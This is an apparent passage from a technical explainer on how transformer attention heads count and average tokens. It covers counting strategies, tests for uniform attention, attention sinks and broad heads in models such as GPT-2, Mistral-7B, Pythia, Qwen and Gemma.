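Behrens and colleagues looked inside models they had trained to report how often each token occurs in a sequence of 10. They distinguish two strategies. In relation-based counting, the attention layer compares tokens, and the number of matches changes a single quantity that the feed-forward layer reads. In inventory-based counting, the attention layer mixes all the tokens together, and the feed-forward layer uses a hidden unit for each kind of token to pick out the right count.

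The strategy depends on details of the architecture. The table shows what the constructions need for a vocabulary of 32 when the token vectors are wide enough to keep all 32 kinds of token separate.

| Attention | BOS token | Strategy | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key scores with softmax | yes | relation-based | 1 |
| Query-key scores without softmax | optional | relation-based | 1 |
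| Query-key scores with softmax | no | inventory-based | 32 |
| Fixed weights, with or without softmax | no | inventory-based | 32 |

The trained models mostly followed this pattern. But when a model had enough hidden units for either strategy, its weights did not clearly show which one it used, and it may have combined them.

The models with fixed weights, which are learned but cannot depend on the tokens, come closest to an averaging head. In one such model, which reached 100% accuracy, each position's attention weight was about 0.16 on itself and about 0.09 on every other position, compared with 0.1 for uniform attention. The extra weight on the current token does not hurt accuracy, because if that token occurs c times, its total weight is about 0.16 + 0.09(c − 1), which is different for every c.

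Behrens and colleagues gave the feed-forward layer artificial mixtures of three token vectors to confirm that it kept an inventory. The predicted count depended mainly on the share of the token whose vector the network had added to the mixture, and only weakly on the shares of the other two.

In the softmax model with BOS, the attention weight on BOS indicated the count. CountAttend, the construction described earlier, gives copies of the current token a high score, so the weight on BOS falls as the count rises. The trained model instead gave matching tokens less weight than different ones, so more matches made the softmax denominator smaller and raised the weight on BOS.

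This works at a fixed length but is unlikely to work at others. For illustration, suppose that before the softmax divides by the total, BOS has a weight of 2, each matching token 0.5 and each different token 1:

| Sequence length | Count | Total | Share of BOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 + 0.5 + 9 = 11.5 | 0.174 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 + 2.5 + 5 = 9.5 | 0.211 |
| 12 | 5 | 2 + 2.5 + 7 = 11.5 | 0.174 |

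At length 10, the two counts produce different shares. But five matches among 12 tokens produce the same share as one among 10, so a feed-forward layer that has learned to convert shares to counts at length 10 would output 1 instead of 5.

### A procedure for testing one head

A test of a single head can begin with its weights. Under a causal mask, uniform attention at position i gives every readable token 1/i. The total difference from this is

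|a_i1 − 1/i| + |a_i2 − 1/i| + … + |a_ii − 1/i|

Half of this total is the share of the weight that is misplaced. If the values lie between 0 and 1, this share is also the largest possible error in the mean. The test texts need to be varied. In a text that repeats one token, a head can give every token the same weight just because all the keys are the same.

The exponential of the entropy summarises the weights in one number, the effective number of tokens the head attends to:

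exp(−(a_i1 log a_i1 + a_i2 log a_i2 + … + a_ii log a_ii))

If k tokens share all the weight equally, the result is k, so for uniform attention it is i. The table shows five heads applied to 1,000 tokens, the first 500 of which are `a` and the rest `b`. The value is 1 for `a` and 0 for every other token, so the true mean is 0.5.

| Weights | Effective number of tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1,000 | 0.5 |
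| Each `a` scores 1 higher than each `b` | 895 | 0.731 |
| Falling by a factor of e every 50 tokens | 136 | 0.00005 |
| 90% on an additional BOS token, the rest equal | 2.8 | 0.05 |
| All on the latest token | 1 | 0 |

A head with a high effective number can still compute an inaccurate mean. The head that favours `a` has an effective number close to 1,000, but its result is far too high because its weights are correlated with the values. A low effective number can also mislead. The fourth head weights every token except BOS equally, so its effective number would be 1,000 if BOS were excluded.

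Repeating the calculation at several positions helps, because the effective number grows in proportion to i for an averaging head but levels off at about 136 for the head whose weights decay with distance.

Attention weights that look nearly equal may still differ in ways that affect the model's output. An experimenter can test this by replacing them with exactly 1/i while the model runs and measuring how much the loss rises on ordinary text. A second run should remove the head's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts. If equal weights leave the loss unchanged but removing the head raises it, the average is useful. If neither change raises the loss, the model may not use the head, or other heads may compensate.

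Changing the length then distinguishes a mean from a sum. Repeating the text leaves an averaging head's output unchanged and doubles a summing head's output. The model's final answer needs a separate check. If the head's output stays the same but the model's count correctly doubles, another component must be supplying the length. If the count does not change, the model may have learned a scaling factor that is correct for only one length.

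The last step is to inspect the head's output. Multiplying a token's vector by W_V and then by W_O, after any normalisation, gives the vector that the token contributes. For a counting head, this vector should differ between the kinds of token it counts and those it doesn't count. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) isolate one head's contribution in a model that processes images and text. A layer's output matrix combines the results of all its heads, so they set every other head's result to zero before applying the matrix. They then translate the output into words from the model's vocabulary.

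They also tested which heads affect the answer by taking pairs of images with different numbers of dots and copying the output of one head at a time from one image's run into the other's. Only 43 of the 784 heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a clear effect in the expected direction. These heads influence the count, but the count may come from comparing or selecting objects rather than from averaging.

### Attention sinks

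Many trained heads put most of their weight on one token, often BOS, whose content is irrelevant. This token is called an attention sink. If its value vector is close to zero, the head outputs almost nothing, which is useful when no token in the text is relevant. An averaging head with equal weights cannot use a sink this way, because its output is the mean of the value vectors of all the tokens it attends to.

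*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) measured attention in all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from novels. About 60% of the attention weight went to sinks, defined broadly to include BOS, the first 64 positions, line breaks and any other token that received more than 5% of a passage's total weight. The share varied by layer, from 84% in layer 2 to 35–39% in layers 0 and 13.

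Some heads used sinks only occasionally. Sinks received at least 90% of the weight on at most 3.8% of queries in half of these heads, and on more than 22.6% of queries in a quarter of them.

To test what the weight on sinks does, Oskin redistributed it evenly over the latest 64 tokens. In both layers tested, this harmed the model's predictions more than removing the whole head. The weight on the sink was therefore not a substitute for a local average. Adding the average introduced information that the rest of the model does not normally receive. The experiment does not show whether an average over the whole text would have done as much harm.

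Large weights on a sink do not rule out counting, however. Suppose BOS has 9,000 times the weight of any other token and a value of 0, and all other tokens have equal scores. The value is 1 for `a`, and half of the other tokens are a's:

| Tokens after BOS | Share of BOS | Result | Result with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.00055 | 0.455 |
| 100 | 98.9% | 0.0055 | 0.495 |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 0.05 | 0.500 |
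| 10,000 | 47.4% | 0.263 | 0.500 |

From 10 to 1,000 tokens, the number of a's rises 100-fold and the result rises 90-fold. The head therefore behaves much more like a sum than a mean, as in the earlier construction with a heavily weighted BOS token. On short texts, its attention map looks the same as an inactive head's. The two differ in whether a later layer uses the small remaining output, which the tests that replace or remove the head can detect.

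### Broad heads in language models

In the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, six of the twelve first-layer heads attend broadly, with weights that fall roughly exponentially over about 50 tokens. The weights also depend on token content. One of the six heads emphasises keywords, another emphasises common function words, and a third treats tokens fairly evenly.

Together, these heads give the feed-forward layer something like a bag of words, a summary of which words occurred recently that mostly ignores their order. Some of the layer's hidden units use this summary to detect religious texts or British English. If the attention weights fall by a factor of e every 50 tokens, the latest 35 tokens receive about half of the total weight, so the heads compute a moving average rather than a prefix mean.

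Mistral-7B also favours nearby tokens. Leaving out the sinks, Oskin found that 52.5% of the weight went to the current token and the 64 before it. At position 1,000, uniform attention would have given them 6.5%. Oskin also sorted the weight into twelve categories, such as the previous token, distant content words and earlier copies of the current token. Of the 1,024 heads, 1,005 were diffuse, meaning that they mixed several categories, though not necessarily with equal weights on the tokens. The median head's largest category held 23% of its weight.

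Heads are closer to uniform early in training. Adler, Byers and Crovella studied this in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), using three Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, whose developers published copies saved during training. For every pair of common tokens, they calculated the average attention the first gives the second across a large collection of texts. They then ran the models on new texts, replacing the weights of every head with these averages, rescaled to add up to 1, and replacing each token's value with the average for that kind of token. This replacement ignores token order.

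For roughly the first 100 training steps, this replacement changed the loss by only a few thousandths of a nat, the unit for losses based on natural logarithms. The models' loss fell by more than three nats over the same steps, so they were learning a great deal, but nothing that required attention to respond to the particular text. The replacement's effect on the loss began to grow after about 128 steps, and it grew sharply around the time the models learned to continue repeated sequences.

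The replacement covered only the 1,000 most common tokens, which made up about 65% of the text. Extending it to the 4,000 most common, which made up about 80%, did not change when the gap appeared.

After correcting for how often each kind of token occurred, the attention a head gave to different kinds typically varied by a factor of about 1.5 at the start of training and more than 20 by the end. Some heads stayed close to their initial, nearly uniform attention. They may compute useful averages or may never have learned anything, and we can't tell which from the weights alone. It would help to test one head at a time, comparing the effect of making its attention weights equal with the effect of removing it.

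Adler and colleagues also tried a cruder replacement in calculations that predict the average vector of each kind of token from layer to layer. They spread each query's attention evenly over the 1,000 kinds. In GPT-2, the similarity between predicted and actual vectors fell from 0.907 to 0.776, where 1 means the same direction. This does not test uniform attention directly, because equal weights in a real text give more total attention to common words, which occur more often, while this replacement treated common and rare words alike.

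Averaging attention over many texts can also make a sharp head look broad. A head that always attends to the token ten places back has an effective number of 1 in every text. But its attention averaged over a large collection is spread over almost the whole vocabulary, because many different words appear ten places back. Researchers therefore have to compute the entropy for each text separately, before any averaging.

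### What the weights leave out

An attention map shows where a head reads, but not what it takes from each token. Adler and colleagues describe a head in GPT-2's second layer that attends widely across the text. For any given current token, at least 90% of the variation in this head's output lies in directions that encode position. The head transports the positions of the tokens it reads, although its broad attention could suggest that it collects word frequencies. With equal weights, such a head would return the average position, which is (i + 1)/2 at position i and depends on the length of the text so far, not on its words.

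A token's vector in a later layer may also contain information about many other tokens. If one head writes a prefix mean at the last position, a head in the next layer can put all its weight on that position and copy the mean. The second head's attention map shows a single token, although its output contains an average over the whole text.

Attention weights can also suggest the wrong counting strategy. In the softmax model without BOS, Behrens and colleagues found higher weights between matching tokens, as expected from relation-based counting. But the model needed about as many hidden units as there were kinds of token, as inventory-based counting requires.

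In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic case by asking recent language models to count short records scattered through a long text. When Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B had to answer immediately, some heads spread their attention over many records. To measure this spread, Shan and colleagues rescaled the weights on the records alone to add up to 1, then divided the effective number of records by the actual number. In texts with 2 to 10 records, the result averaged 81.2% for the 32 selected heads in Qwen and 80.3% for the six in Gemma.

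These heads are broad, but the figures do not show that they weight all the records equally. A head that put equal weight on eight of ten records and none on the other two would also score 80%. The selection favoured broad heads, because the researchers ranked heads by this ratio multiplied by the total weight on the records. Individual heads also put more weight on records in particular parts of the text.

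Removing the selected heads at the position where the model gives its answer provides stronger evidence that they matter. In Qwen, this changed the reported count by an average of 54.5% of the true count, compared with 4.0% when the researchers removed randomly chosen heads from the same layers. In Gemma, the figures were 24.7% and 6.0%. The researchers did not test equal weights, so the results show that the model needs these heads but not that it needs an average.

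The values suggest another way in which an average could supply the count. Shan and colleagues found that the vector at the end of each record contains an approximate running number. A linear formula could predict whether a record was the first, second or third with an R² of 0.91 in Qwen and 0.83 in Gemma, where 1 would be perfect. If the records contained exact numbers from 1 to N, a head that averaged them equally would return

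(1 + 2 + … + N)/N = (N + 1)/2

For ten records numbered 1 to 10, the average is 5.5, and doubling it and subtracting 1 gives 10. The head would not have to compute a sum, because earlier layers would already have counted the records. On an attention map, this head would look the same as one that averages a marker for "record".

It is uncertain whether the models use these running numbers in this way. When Shan and colleagues shifted the vectors at the last record in the direction that encodes the number, the models' answers did not reliably rise or fall with the shift. The encoding was also noisy, since matching each vector to the closest average vector for a running number identified the right number only 46% of the time in Qwen and 40% in Gemma.

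When models had to count immediately, median accuracy across 12 groups of models and texts of 1,000 tokens fell from 100% for three records to 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. When they could write out their reasoning first, they listed the records one by one, and accuracy rose by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. In Qwen and Gemma, a series of lookups replaced broad attention, with the most relevant heads attending mainly to the next record on the list.
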